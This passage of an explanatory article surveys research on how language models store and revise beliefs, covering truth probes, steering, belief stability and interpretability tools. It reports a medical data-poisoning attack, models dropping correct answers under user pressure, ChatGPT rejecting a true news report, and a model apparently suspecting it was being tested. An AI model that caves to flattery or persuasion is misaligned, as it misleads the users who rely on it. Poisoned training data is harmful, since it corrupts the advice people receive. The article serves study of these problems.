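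Churina and colleagues also compared an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with a much later one, converting the activations at each layer into scores for the true and false answers. For a question about zebras, "zebra" scored higher in both checkpoints up to layer 8, after which "okapi" scored higher in the later one. For a question about the fastest animal, the right answer scored higher in the later checkpoint until the last layers, from about layer 26. These are only two examples, and nobody altered the layers to test whether they caused the errors, but the results are consistent with Pham and colleagues' suggestion that an old claim can remain in the model alongside the one that overrides it.

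Some common facts, such as which animal runs fastest, were among the easiest to replace, while the year of a major influenza epidemic was among the hardest. This fits poorly with the idea that repetition makes a fact harder to replace, but Churina and colleagues did not count how often each fact appeared in the original training data.

Much smaller amounts of false text can still affect a model. According to NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, the neurosurgeon Eric Oermann and his team added machine-written medical misinformation to the Pile to simulate an attack on a model's training data. Their study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. According to the passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. This took 2,000 articles and cost five dollars.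 According to TechSpot, models trained on misinformation also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that were not targeted. Standard medical benchmarks did not detect the damage. A program that checked the models' output against a database of medical relationships caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

The 0.001% is a share of all the training text, while the 10% in Churina and colleagues' experiment is a share of only the text written around the facts they were testing. The share of false text on a particular subject probably matters more than its share of all the training text. Two thousand articles are a tiny part of 100 billion training tokens but a much larger part of the text about vaccines.

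### Why errors can cancel out

Even if a model mostly reproduces what is common in its training text, it can be more reliable than its sources when they make different mistakes. Suppose 100 documents give the date of a battle. Forty have the right date, and the other 60 are divided evenly among 30 wrong ones. A model that matched these frequencies would give the right date a probability of 40% and each wrong date 2%. If it always answered with the most probable date, it would always be right, although most of the documents are wrong. But if the 60 mistaken documents all gave the same date, that date would have a probability of 60%, and the model would always choose it.

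*Transcendence* (2024) proves a version of this argument for models trained on the output of many fallible experts. Choosing the most probable output amounts to a majority vote among the experts, which can outperform every one of them. In practice, this requires diverse data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes the condition as uncorrelated errors among the experts.

A more ambitious argument is that training favours truth beyond its frequency. True claims fit together, so learning one helps to predict documents about many others, while an isolated error helps only with documents that repeat it. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* tests this with small models trained from scratch on mathematics problems, half of them solved correctly and half incorrectly. It measures

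share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong answers)

A model that only matched frequencies would score 50%. The probabilities of all the wrong answers have to be added up, because scattered errors split the probability between them and each one alone looks unlikely compared with the true answer. The table shows the results for models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights.

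| How the wrong answers arose | Share for the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5% to 56.8% |
| From one consistent false rule | 49.3% to 50.7% |
| From a rule that used a digit in the problem to choose the error | 43.1% to 44.7% |

Truth had a small advantage over random errors but none over a consistent false rule. When the false rule was more common, the model usually favored it. With 60% of the text false, a model assigned the false solution a higher probability in 72% of pairs, and with 80% false, in 90%. The lowest shares in the table may reflect lower confidence in the right answer rather than a preference for the false one.

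Konstantin Krestnikov originally argued that models favour truth because it is simpler to compress, but he withdrew that claim after better measurements. Models did favour the truth over one consistent false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, and the reason is unknown. Still, these experiments are much stronger evidence that models favour truth because errors disagree with one another than that they favour it because true claims fit together.

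Prediction may also reward a model for noticing that a text is unreliable. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, argue that false statements tend to appear together. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat, so a model that recognises the first claim as false can better predict the second. In their simplified model, either every statement in a text is true or every answer is random. If a fraction ρ of texts are true, knowing which kind a text is saves up to

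H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per answer. This is 1 bit when half the texts are true but only 0.08 bits when 99% are, so a model gains little from tracking truth if falsehoods are rare.

Ravfogel and colleagues' evidence from real text is that pairs of events labelled "certainly false" occurred in the same news article about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, not whether the writer is mistaken. In their artificial data, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often with its subject. A model could learn from such data to separate orthodox writers from unorthodox ones without learning which of them are right.

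### When the majority is wrong

If hundreds of websites copy the claim that people can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon, they all make the same error, and training counts each copy as separate evidence even though the copies have one origin. Krestnikov's experiment with Wikipedia text suggests that even absurd claims can compete with true ones if they are consistent. He replaced names throughout half of the paragraphs, always changing "France" to "Japan" and "Paris" to "Tokyo", and the models showed no preference for the real version.

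One-sided coverage can mislead a model even when none of the text is duplicated. Suppose a manufacturer publishes 200 articles about the benefits of a supplement, and two research teams that found no benefit publish one paper each. The favourable claim appears more often, and if the articles read like news reports, their style probably also makes the model more likely to adopt it. People who find that a product has no effect often don't write about it, so their evidence never enters the training text.

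Facts that have changed are harder still, because the old documents were right when people wrote them. Ten years of web pages might give a town library's Saturday closing time as five o'clock, while one new notice gives it as two. A model might learn to give more weight to recent text. In one experiment, Li and colleagues marked each biography with a newspaper's issue number, and the model learned to favour biographies with numbers above or below 1,000, depending on which group agreed with the majority. But when a fact has just changed, most of the text is old, so agreement with the majority would favour the outdated answer. Dates in the text can remove the contradiction, since "closed at five in 2019" and "closes at two in 2026" can both be true, but a web page that gives only the opening hours has no date to learn from.

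## Looking for beliefs inside the network

If a model's training text gives a library's closing time as both five o'clock and two o'clock, its answer in one conversation doesn't show whether it treats the time it gives as true. It might instead be repeating a common phrase or telling the user what they expect to hear. To find out, researchers look for a pattern in the model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, usually with a tool called a truth probe.

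### How a truth probe works

To build a truth probe, researchers collect short statements that nobody disputes, half of them true and half false. They run each one through the model and record the activations at the last token, where attention has gathered information from the whole sentence. They then fit a classifier that converts this list of numbers, h, into a probability that the statement is true:

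p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight in w, adds up the products and a constant b, and uses σ to convert the total to a value between 0 and 1. The weights in w define a "truth direction", because moving h in that direction raises the probe's probability of "true". Fitting changes only w and b, not the model. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted their probes to 70% of 1,594 sentences, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and tested them on the rest. In their main model, Llama 3.1 8B, h contains 4,096 numbers.

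Suppose instead that h is just two numbers, (1, 2) for "Paris is in France" and (−1, −2) for "Paris is in Australia". Fitting a probe to these two sentences pushes w in the direction (1, 2) and leaves b at 0. The table shows the results for w = (1, 2), including two sentences not used in the fitting.

| Statement | h | w·h | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 5 | 99.3% |
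| Paris is in Australia | (−1, −2) | −5 | 0.7% |
| Paris is not in Australia | (1, −2) | −3 | 4.7% |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 3 | 95.3% |

The probe gets both of the new sentences wrong. In this example, the first number tracks truth in every sentence, while the second tracks it only in sentences without "not" and reverses in sentences with it. Both numbers track truth in the first two sentences, so fitting the probe to those alone could not separate them. Fitting it to all four would push w towards (1, 0), and the probe would then classify every sentence correctly.

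### Early probes and the word "not"

The first probes made mistakes of this kind. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) describes two early methods. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks on the activations from labelled statements. Collin Burns and colleagues used no labels, but added "True" or "False" to the end of each statement and searched for a direction in the activations that gave the two versions consistent, opposite values.

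In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both methods and found that the methods "fail to generalize in very basic ways". Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements they were trained on. The tests used LLaMA 30b, according to Levinstein and Herrmann's summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark were more optimistic in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They found that simple, unambiguous statements separated into true and false along a straight line in the activations. In larger models, the same direction separated true from false across more varied subjects and sentence structures. The direction of one of their probes is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, so it needs hardly any fitting.

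Poulis and colleagues have since shown that the problem with "not" depends on which layer the researchers read. They scored their probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. From layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, a probe fitted to sentences without "not" was almost perfect on sentences of the same kind. But on negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. The probes from the middle layers separated true from false statements in both kinds of sentence.

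Poulis and colleagues measured two directions that correspond to the two numbers in the Paris example. At layer 7, the direction that flips with "not" explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the steady direction explained about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third, and by the middle layers the steady direction dominated. The model seems to work out whether a sentence is true in stages, so a probe applied at too early a layer finds an intermediate result.

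### Truth, common wording or common opinion

Even a probe that handles "not" may do well by detecting familiar wording rather than truth, since true statements tend to use more familiar combinations of words. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that 21 models assigned to the key words in different kinds of statement. On average, the probabilities were highest for true statements, followed by false ones, then statements from fiction, then statements about invented things.

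Marks and Tegmark built a dataset called "likely" that helps researchers check for this. It contains text that states no facts, followed by a token to which the model assigns either a high or a low probability. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on this dataset alone and tested them on true and false statements. Probes trained on how an MLP layer acted on its input transferred better than probes trained on the activations themselves. The paper treats this as evidence that its method captures the process of producing a true statement. But the probes had learned only to recognise plausible text, so any success at separating true from false statements also shows how closely plausibility and truth are related.

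Negated sentences help to separate truth from familiar wording. "Paris" and "France" often appear together, so a probe that tracked this association would label "Paris is not in France" as true. The early-layer probes made this kind of mistake and the middle-layer probes did not, which is good evidence that the middle layers contain more than word association.

A probe might also track what most people would say, which is harder to rule out. Everyone agrees that Paris is in France, so testing a probe on sentences about cities cannot show whether it tracks truth or common opinion. Common opinion is also consistent enough to satisfy the condition Burns and colleagues used. A better test would use claims that most people get wrong, labelled by someone who knows the answer. Knowing what a model believes is also most useful when its belief might differ from popular opinion.

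A probe could also exploit clues in a model's own answers. For instance, if wrong answers tend to be longer, a probe can score well by measuring length. To prevent this, Bhandari and colleagues had three small models answer trivia questions, added "True" or "False" after each answer, and trained probes to predict whether the added word was correct. Right and wrong answers were equally common, and "True" and "False" followed each kind equally often. Neither the answer's style nor the added word could therefore help a probe that had no information about whether the answer was right.

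The table compares this method with a conventional probe on Gemma 2 2B. Both learned only from the first set of trivia questions.

| Questions | Conventional probe (AUROC) | Controlled probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from the same set | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| HaluEval, a second set | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| PopQA, questions about obscure subjects | 0.54 | 0.65 |

The conventional probe apparently relied on clues specific to the first set, though the comparison is imperfect because the two probes also used activations from different tokens. Across the three models, the controlled probes scored 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA. So these models contain some general information about whether their answers are right, but a probe that ranks a right answer above a wrong one only 65% of the time is a poor basis for judging any single answer.

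The probes in Bhandari and colleagues' experiment were small neural networks, which mostly beat straight-line classifiers. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found the opposite for plain statements. One possible reason is that Bhandari and colleagues' probes had to combine the answer's correctness with the added word. A straight-line classifier can do that only if the model has already combined them.

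### Whether there is one truth direction

A truth probe can work on any subject only if the model represents truth in much the same way across subjects. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) notes that a probe fitted to a few datasets may pick up their quirks. Its probes transferred better when trained on more than 40 datasets. Some models may also lack the direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) concludes that simple probes can find it when a model represents truth distinctly. Its probes transferred well to logical variations of simple statements but less well to question-answering tests.

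Difficulty may explain part of that gap. Poulis and colleagues tried sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on such five-city lists scored 0.82, so the activations contained information about whether the count was right. But a probe trained on two-city lists scored only 0.57 on the five-city lists. Probes also became less accurate as arithmetic sentences grew from one operation to three.

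The prompt also affects what probes find. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, the truth direction in the early and middle layers became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. Some probes also transferred better with the question. Those trained on two-step arithmetic did poorly on facts about cities without it but scored 0.96 with it. The model may do more to work out whether a sentence is true when it is asked, so a probe used while the model is only reading the sentence could miss a judgement the model would make if asked.

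*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) offers a way to reconcile these results, arguing that models contain several truth directions, from very general ones to ones that work in a single subject. Probes generalised well across most of the types of truth it tested, which included definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They failed on sycophantic lying, in which a model says something false to please the user. Post-training had moved this kind of lying further from the other types in the models' activations, so probes may be least reliable in the conversations where people most want to know whether a chatbot believes what it says.

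Probes also appear to depend on the surface form of a sentence. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that rewording statements or adding typing errors weakened the separation between true and false ones, although neither changes the meaning.

### Steering

A probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the model may never use it. To find out, researchers change the activations along the probe's direction while the model is running:

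new h = h + α × w

where α sets the size of the push. In the two-number example, "Paris is in Australia" has the activations (−1, −2). With w = (1, 2) and α = 2, a researcher adds (2, 4) and gets (1, 2), the activations for "Paris is in France". The later layers then continue from the altered numbers. If the model now treats the false sentence as true, the direction affects its output. A push that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the researcher may have altered the wrong layer.

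Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used steering to compare probes in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025). Their own probe sorts statements into true, false and neither. Pushing activations along its "true" direction changed the models' output more than pushing along any other probe's direction. At the largest push, it scored 0.439 on their measure of the effect, compared with 0.155 for the weakest probe. The effect also grew with the size of the push, as expected if the models use that direction.

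However, steering does not show that a direction represents truth. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that one direction affected the output even though its probe had failed their tests of accuracy and generalisation. Steering might also only make the model more likely to output the word "true". A task that never mentions truth, such as planning a visit to Australia's parliament, would be a more convincing test.

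### Which beliefs are easily disturbed

An ingrained belief has to last, and two recent studies by overlapping teams tested whether models' beliefs do. In the first, from November 2025, Dies, Maynard and colleagues used statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some were true, some were false and some were neither. The "neither" group included familiar fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, and claims about invented places, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

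The researchers first asked each model whether true statements were correct, offering "true", "false" and "neither" as answers. They then put 100 of the "neither" statements in the context and asked again. The retraction rate is the share of true statements the model had accepted that it no longer called true:

retraction rate = accepted at first but not later / accepted at first

The table gives the median rates across the 21 models. The researchers made up two sets of names, one with letter patterns like those of real names and one with patterns like those of fictional names.

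| Statements in the context | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, resembling real names | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, resembling fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| All statements from fiction | 27% | 34% |
| Only statements true in their fiction | 17% | 29% |

Unfamiliar statements affected the models much more than familiar fiction did. Odd spelling is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the invented names had realistic letter patterns. But 100 sentences about places that don't exist might lead a model to treat the whole exercise as being about made-up places, and so to choose "neither". That would count as a retraction even if the model's belief about the real city was unchanged.

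In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then relabelled some of the "neither" statements as true and trained it again. This time the retraction rate was below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. Relabelling changes the probe but not the model's activations, which makes the gap between the two versions less surprising. The low rates show that the retrained probe could classify the new statements as true and still classify most of the old ones as true, but not that the models would have kept those beliefs under pressure.

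"Familiarity" in these results refers mainly to the statements that disturbed the models' beliefs. Dies, Maynard and colleagues also looked for patterns among the beliefs that models gave up. These included rare or obscure concepts in 15 of the 21 models and technical terms in 12. This fits the evidence that models learn rare facts less securely, but the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers used another language model to generate the themes before reviewing them. Some of the statements were also debatable, such as "A violin is a string."

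The second study, from September 2026, asks how well a belief survives alongside the model's other beliefs. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that believes Oslo is in Norway but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo may look as strong as its belief that Paris is in France, yet be more fragile. They define the stability of a belief P as

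stability(P) = number of statements x for which Pr(P | x) > t / number of statements x

Here x ranges over every other statement in the test that the model does not reject, Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the threshold for belief. They estimate Pr(P | x) by running a sentence of the form "Given x, P" through the model and reading its activations with a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither. They set t to the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the probe classifies as beliefs. If a belief stays above the threshold for 176 of 200 statements, its stability is 0.88.

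That was the median across 12 models of each model's average score for cities, compared with 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings. In a typical model, the strength of a belief alone explained less than half of the variation in stability. The same beliefs also tended to be unusually stable or fragile for their strength in different models, so the measure isn't just noise. Beliefs were not consistently more stable in larger models.

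Because the measure gives every x the same weight, a single relevant statement can barely affect the score. Of 200 statements, perhaps only one places Oslo in Sweden, while the rest concern other cities. If only that one disturbed the belief, stability would still be 0.995. A low score therefore probably means that irrelevant statements disturb the reading, which is a sign of fragility but a different problem from the one in the Oslo example.

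Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad tested whether stability predicts behaviour by pairing beliefs of similar strength but different stability and having a simulated user challenge each one three times. The less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The median differences were small, at 0.011 to 0.026 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below it in one. Movement in either direction counted, including when a belief grew stronger under challenge. This is modest evidence that the internal measure is related to behaviour, but it is not enough to predict whether a particular belief will survive an argument.

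The exact scores also depend on how the conditional probabilities are estimated. A second method ranked beliefs similarly but put most scores closer to 1. A high score is not always desirable, since a false belief that no evidence could shift would also be very stable.

### Translating activations into text

Researchers use a truth probe to answer one question they chose in advance. Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language, so they can reveal things nobody thought to ask about. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one such tool, trained at Anthropic using two copies of the model under study. The first copy turns a list of activations into a short description, and the second reconstructs the activations from that description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction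 close to the original, and the reconstructions eventually captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, so the researchers checked them in other ways. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The tool's description mentioned a rabbit before the model began the next line. The researchers changed the description to one about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and steered the model with the difference. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time.

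The tool also helped explain why an early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Its descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented Russian as the user's first language. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages.

But the descriptions can contain invented details. For a text about a historical dynasty, the tool might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens. They could not directly check what the model believed, so they tested whether the descriptions changed as expected. For example, signs that the model suspected it was being tested were more common in actual tests than in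 ordinary use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

Like probes, these tools read only the activations that a particular text produces, so they cannot list everything a model has stored in its weights. They are more useful for forming a hypothesis about one conversation, which researchers can then check by steering the model, changing the prompt or searching the training data. Probes can help show whether a model believes a particular claim, including one researchers implanted by further training, but a reading of "true" is not proof.

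Developers increasingly need such readings, because a model's written reasoning reveals less when the model can solve problems without writing down the steps. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Anthropic already monitors its models using tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

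## Correcting a model in conversation

The simplest way to correct a chatbot is to show it evidence that it is wrong. In *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, Earp (2026) describes trying this with ChatGPT 5.2 on 6 January 2026. He had read in the *New York Times* that the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the prize, and he asked the chatbot why. ChatGPT replied that she had not won it, but had received the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize in 2024, which people often loosely call a peace prize.

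Earp then pasted in the newspaper's sentence. ChatGPT called the passage "factually wrong", suggested that the *Times* had confused the two prizes, and recommended a correction. In fact, Machado had won the Nobel Peace Prize three months earlier, and Earp considers the award's recency an essential part of the story.

Chatbots also make the opposite mistake and abandon a correct answer because a user disagrees. The two problems are hard to fix together, because a model that accepts corrections more readily may also be easier to mislead.

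### When context contradicts the weights

Earp's first question did not say why Machado had won or give any details of the award, so ChatGPT relied on its weights. Once he had pasted the newspaper's sentence, it competed with what the weights contained about Machado. A rule from probability theory describes how the two should combine:

odds after the evidence = odds before × strength of the evidence

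The strength of a piece of evidence is how many times more likely we would be to see it if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the model starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 that Machado has won, and the *Times* is 1,000 times more likely to print the sentence if she has than if she hasn't. Seeing the sentence in the *Times* then raises the probability to only 9%. A second, independent report of the same strength would raise it to 99%.

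The starting probability in this example is too low. A model's training text can't mention a prize that the committee announced after the text ends, so the lack of any mention is poor evidence that nobody won. A model that allowed for this might start at 1 in 100, and the newspaper's sentence alone would then raise the probability to 91%.

Some of the same factors affect what a transformer does, though it does not have to follow this rule. One is the strength of the stored fact. The small models that Gottesman and colleagues trained on Wikipedia were less likely to repeat a falsehood from the prompt if the two terms of the true fact had often appeared together in training. Another is whether the model can plausibly explain the evidence away. Machado had won the Sakharov Prize, so a mix-up at the newspaper seemed more likely.

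A model's earlier answer also affects how it responds to correction, because the answer stays in the context. Researchers can ask a model for its confidence without letting it see its earlier answer, which is impossible with people. Kumaran and colleagues (2025) used this method in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* and found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview became more confident in an answer because they had chosen it, and so resisted changing their minds. But the models also gave far more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed with them, which the rule above does not justify.

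These two biases could explain why the same model can seem to resist correction in one conversation and give in too easily in another. They also suggest that Earp might have done better to put the article in the first message of a new conversation, where there would have been no earlier denial for ChatGPT to stay consistent with.

### Giving up correct answers

Researchers noticed early on that chatbots abandon correct answers when users argue against them. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) had a simulated user argue for wrong solutions to problems that ChatGPT could solve. The researchers ran each debate twice, once with each side speaking first. ChatGPT gave in at least once on 42% of the mathematics problems and 79% of the formal logic problems. It often gave in even when it had judged the user's solution wrong before the debate.

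Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested six models on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and hate speech. They sent the models up to four messages in a row, written by GPT-4o, that argued for the wrong answer through repetition, logic, claims of credibility or appeals to emotion. After each message, they asked the question again separately and left that exchange out of the conversation. They measured this answer rather than the reply to the message, because a reply can politely reject an argument even as the model's answer shifts.

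The robustness score is the percentage of questions on which the model did not switch from a right answer to a wrong one. On general knowledge, GPT-4o mini scored 84.0% and Llama 3.2 3B scored 4.3%. These scores somewhat overstate robustness, because questions that the model got wrong from the start count in its favor. Scores were lowest on medical questions, averaging 18.0% across the six models. Larger models did not always score higher. The version of Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion weights averaged 32.5% over the three subjects, compared with 49.3% for the version with 7 billion.

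Newer systems have the same weakness. At the COP31 conference in Turkey in November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a test of AI models' knowledge of climate science. According to *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN News report carried by Global Issues, the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing and later by claiming expertise and inventing evidence. Every model abandoned some of its correct answers, and some models agreed, for example, that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. About eight in ten of the changes came at the first sign of disagreement.

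The 80% is a share of the answers that changed, not of all answers. The Ukrainian site InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points in the 15 models. Euronews' *Can you trust AI on climate?* (2026) puts their accuracy in English at about 90% before any challenge. If the models started near that level, they lost a little over a third of their correct answers overall, and roughly three in ten as soon as the user objected. The user had offered no evidence at that point, so the models were responding to the disagreement itself.

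### Whether confidence predicts standing firm

A model should sometimes defer when challenged, because it is sometimes wrong. *Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?* (2025) proposes a standard that both deferential and stubborn models can meet. On average, a model should defer no more often when it is confident in an answer than when it is uncertain. A model that defers on 60% of its uncertain answers and 20% of its confident ones is "belief-consistent", and so is one that defers on 10% and 5%. A model that defers on 10% of its uncertain answers and 30% of its confident ones is not.

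Huang and colleagues' results partly fit this standard. They asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 5, and answers that started with lower ratings were more likely to change. The ratings also fell from round to round before an answer changed, so a drop in confidence could serve as a warning. But asking for the ratings lowered robustness in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject, and GPT-4o mini lost 18.7 percentage points on average. The researchers had expected the opposite, because people tend to hold an attitude more firmly after expressing it repeatedly.

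A model can be belief-consistent and still defend wrong answers if its confidence has little to do with accuracy. The two seem to be only weakly related in models that reason at length before answering. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.07 between such models' confidence and their correctness, and an AUROC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. The paper attributes this partly to overconfidence caused by the long reasoning. A defence based on confidence scores also failed, and giving the models random scores worked better than giving them their real ones.

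### Core beliefs and a friendly persona

Sokol and colleagues tested core beliefs in dialogues that pressed models much harder than the climate test did, but on claims that hardly anyone disputes, such as that the Earth is round. All 16 models eventually endorsed a falsehood or suspended judgement.

The argument that worked on the most resistant models went roughly as follows. The model admits that it learned everything from training text, and then that it cannot check the reliability of that text without relying on what the text taught it. The user concludes that the model has no right to reject any particular claim, including that the Earth is flat. The argument is weak, since people can't check their senses without relying on them either, and it would count equally against the user's claim. A model could have admitted that it had no reply and still kept its belief, but Sokol and colleagues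 report that no model did so at the point where it gave way.

In the supplement to an earlier version of their study, Sokol and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 held firm in all 65 turns across the five claims, while the smaller GPT-5 mini gave way on every claim. To test whether resistance depends on the character a model has been told to play, they then gave GPT-5.2 a "friendly" persona and questioned it about the Moon landings. After extended pressure, it withdrew its claim that the landings had happened and gave the probability as 50%, which it described as a way to express suspended judgement.

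This shows that GPT-5.2 can give in when it has a friendly persona, but it is weak evidence that the friendliness was the cause. The researchers tried the persona on only one model and one claim. The later version of their study also reports that GPT-5.2 gave in without the persona when they pressed harder.

Huang and colleagues provide better evidence that personas matter, because they asked the same questions with and without a persona. Instructions telling GPT-4o mini that it had low self-esteem reduced its robustness on general knowledge from 84.0% to 64.5%. The same instructions hardly affected Llama 3.3 70B and slightly raised Mistral 7B's score, so a persona that makes one model less robust may not have that effect on another.

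Some models also returned to their original position under continued pressure. Gemini 3 Pro agreed that evolution is false, then refused to repeat it when the user demanded a final statement, saying it had been trying to follow the user's framework. The model evidently still had access to its original belief while denying it.

### Where resistance comes from

When a user disputes a correct answer, a model may keep it because training stored that particular fact firmly, or because later training taught the model to keep its answers under disagreement in general. Gottesman and colleagues' models are evidence of the first cause, since nobody had trained them to handle disagreement.

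Huang and colleagues' attempts to make models more robust show how much the second kind can add. They chose questions on which the models had earlier given in. In one version they instructed each model to keep its correct answers when faced with persuasive arguments, and in another they fine-tuned it on 400 examples of resisting persuasion. The table shows the robustness scores.

| Model | No change | Instruction | Fine-tuning |
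|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |

An instruction doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't have strengthened the stored facts. GPT-4o mini must already have been able to defend most of these answers, and abandoned them because of how it responds to disagreement. The poor result for fine-tuned Llama is harder to interpret because the training methods differed as well as the models. The researchers trained GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service and the other models with a form of low-rank adaptation.

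The test also has a serious gap, because every argument in it was for a wrong answer. A model that ignored everything the user said would score 100%, and it would behave just as ChatGPT did with Earp. To show that training has improved a model's judgement, researchers would need to test it on both true and false corrections.

Developers now train for this kind of resistance. According to Sokol and colleagues, OpenAI reports training GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, and Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 using artificial examples of users pushing back. This training may be why the newer models in their study withstood appeals to friendship that had worked on older ones, but the study cannot separate the effects of pretraining, later training and the developers' standing instructions. Sokol and colleagues suggest checking whether the resistance extends to kinds of pressure and claims that a model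 has not been trained on. If it doesn't, the model has probably learned only to recognise certain tricks.

### Admitting a mistake

A model sometimes gives a wrong answer even when its weights contain the right information. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied whether models take back such answers without being prompted by a user. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but correctly answer "Chicago" when asked where she was born. Yang and Jia collected wrong answers that the model contradicted in this way, placed each after its question, and let the model continue writing.

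The models rarely corrected themselves. Llama 3.1 8B retracted 25% of its wrong answers about people's professions and birthplaces, OLMo 2 7B retracted 13%, and Qwen 2.5 7B retracted 11%. When asked to name a celebrity's child, they retracted 15%, 2% and 3% of their wrong answers, respectively.

Yang and Jia found a possible explanation using truth probes, which they trained on other sets of questions and applied to the models' activations just after each answer. The probe scores matched whether a model would retract an answer better than they matched whether the answer was correct. Scores were low for answers the model later retracted and high for answers it let stand, including wrong ones. So a model can have information that contradicts its answer and still treat the answer as correct.

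Steering showed that the activations behind this reading help cause retractions. When the researchers pushed the activations towards "incorrect", the models retracted more than 70% of all their answers. When they pushed towards "correct", retractions almost disappeared. But the push towards "incorrect" also made the models take back many right answers, so it did not improve their judgment. In one version of the experiment, Llama retracted 97% of its wrong answers after this push, but only half of the answers it retracted were wrong.

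Part of the effect came from steering the model to keep writing. Llama usually stopped straight after its answer, but when steered towards "incorrect" it went on to add details such as a birthplace, which could expose the mistake. Adding the word "is" after the answer, without steering, raised the share of wrong answers it retracted on the first set of questions from 26% to 57%. Fine-tuning on examples of good retractions also helped, at least on similar questions, and made the probe's readings more accurate.

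These were small models answering without reasoning first, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current chatbots. But the method could help show whether persuasion changes only what a model says, which the persuasion experiments leave open. If a model told a user that the Earth was flat while a probe still marked the claim as false, it would probably just be going along with the user. If the probe's reading changed too, the conversation would have changed something inside the model as well as its answer. Sokol and colleagues propose a similar check.

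### Using a correction in reasoning

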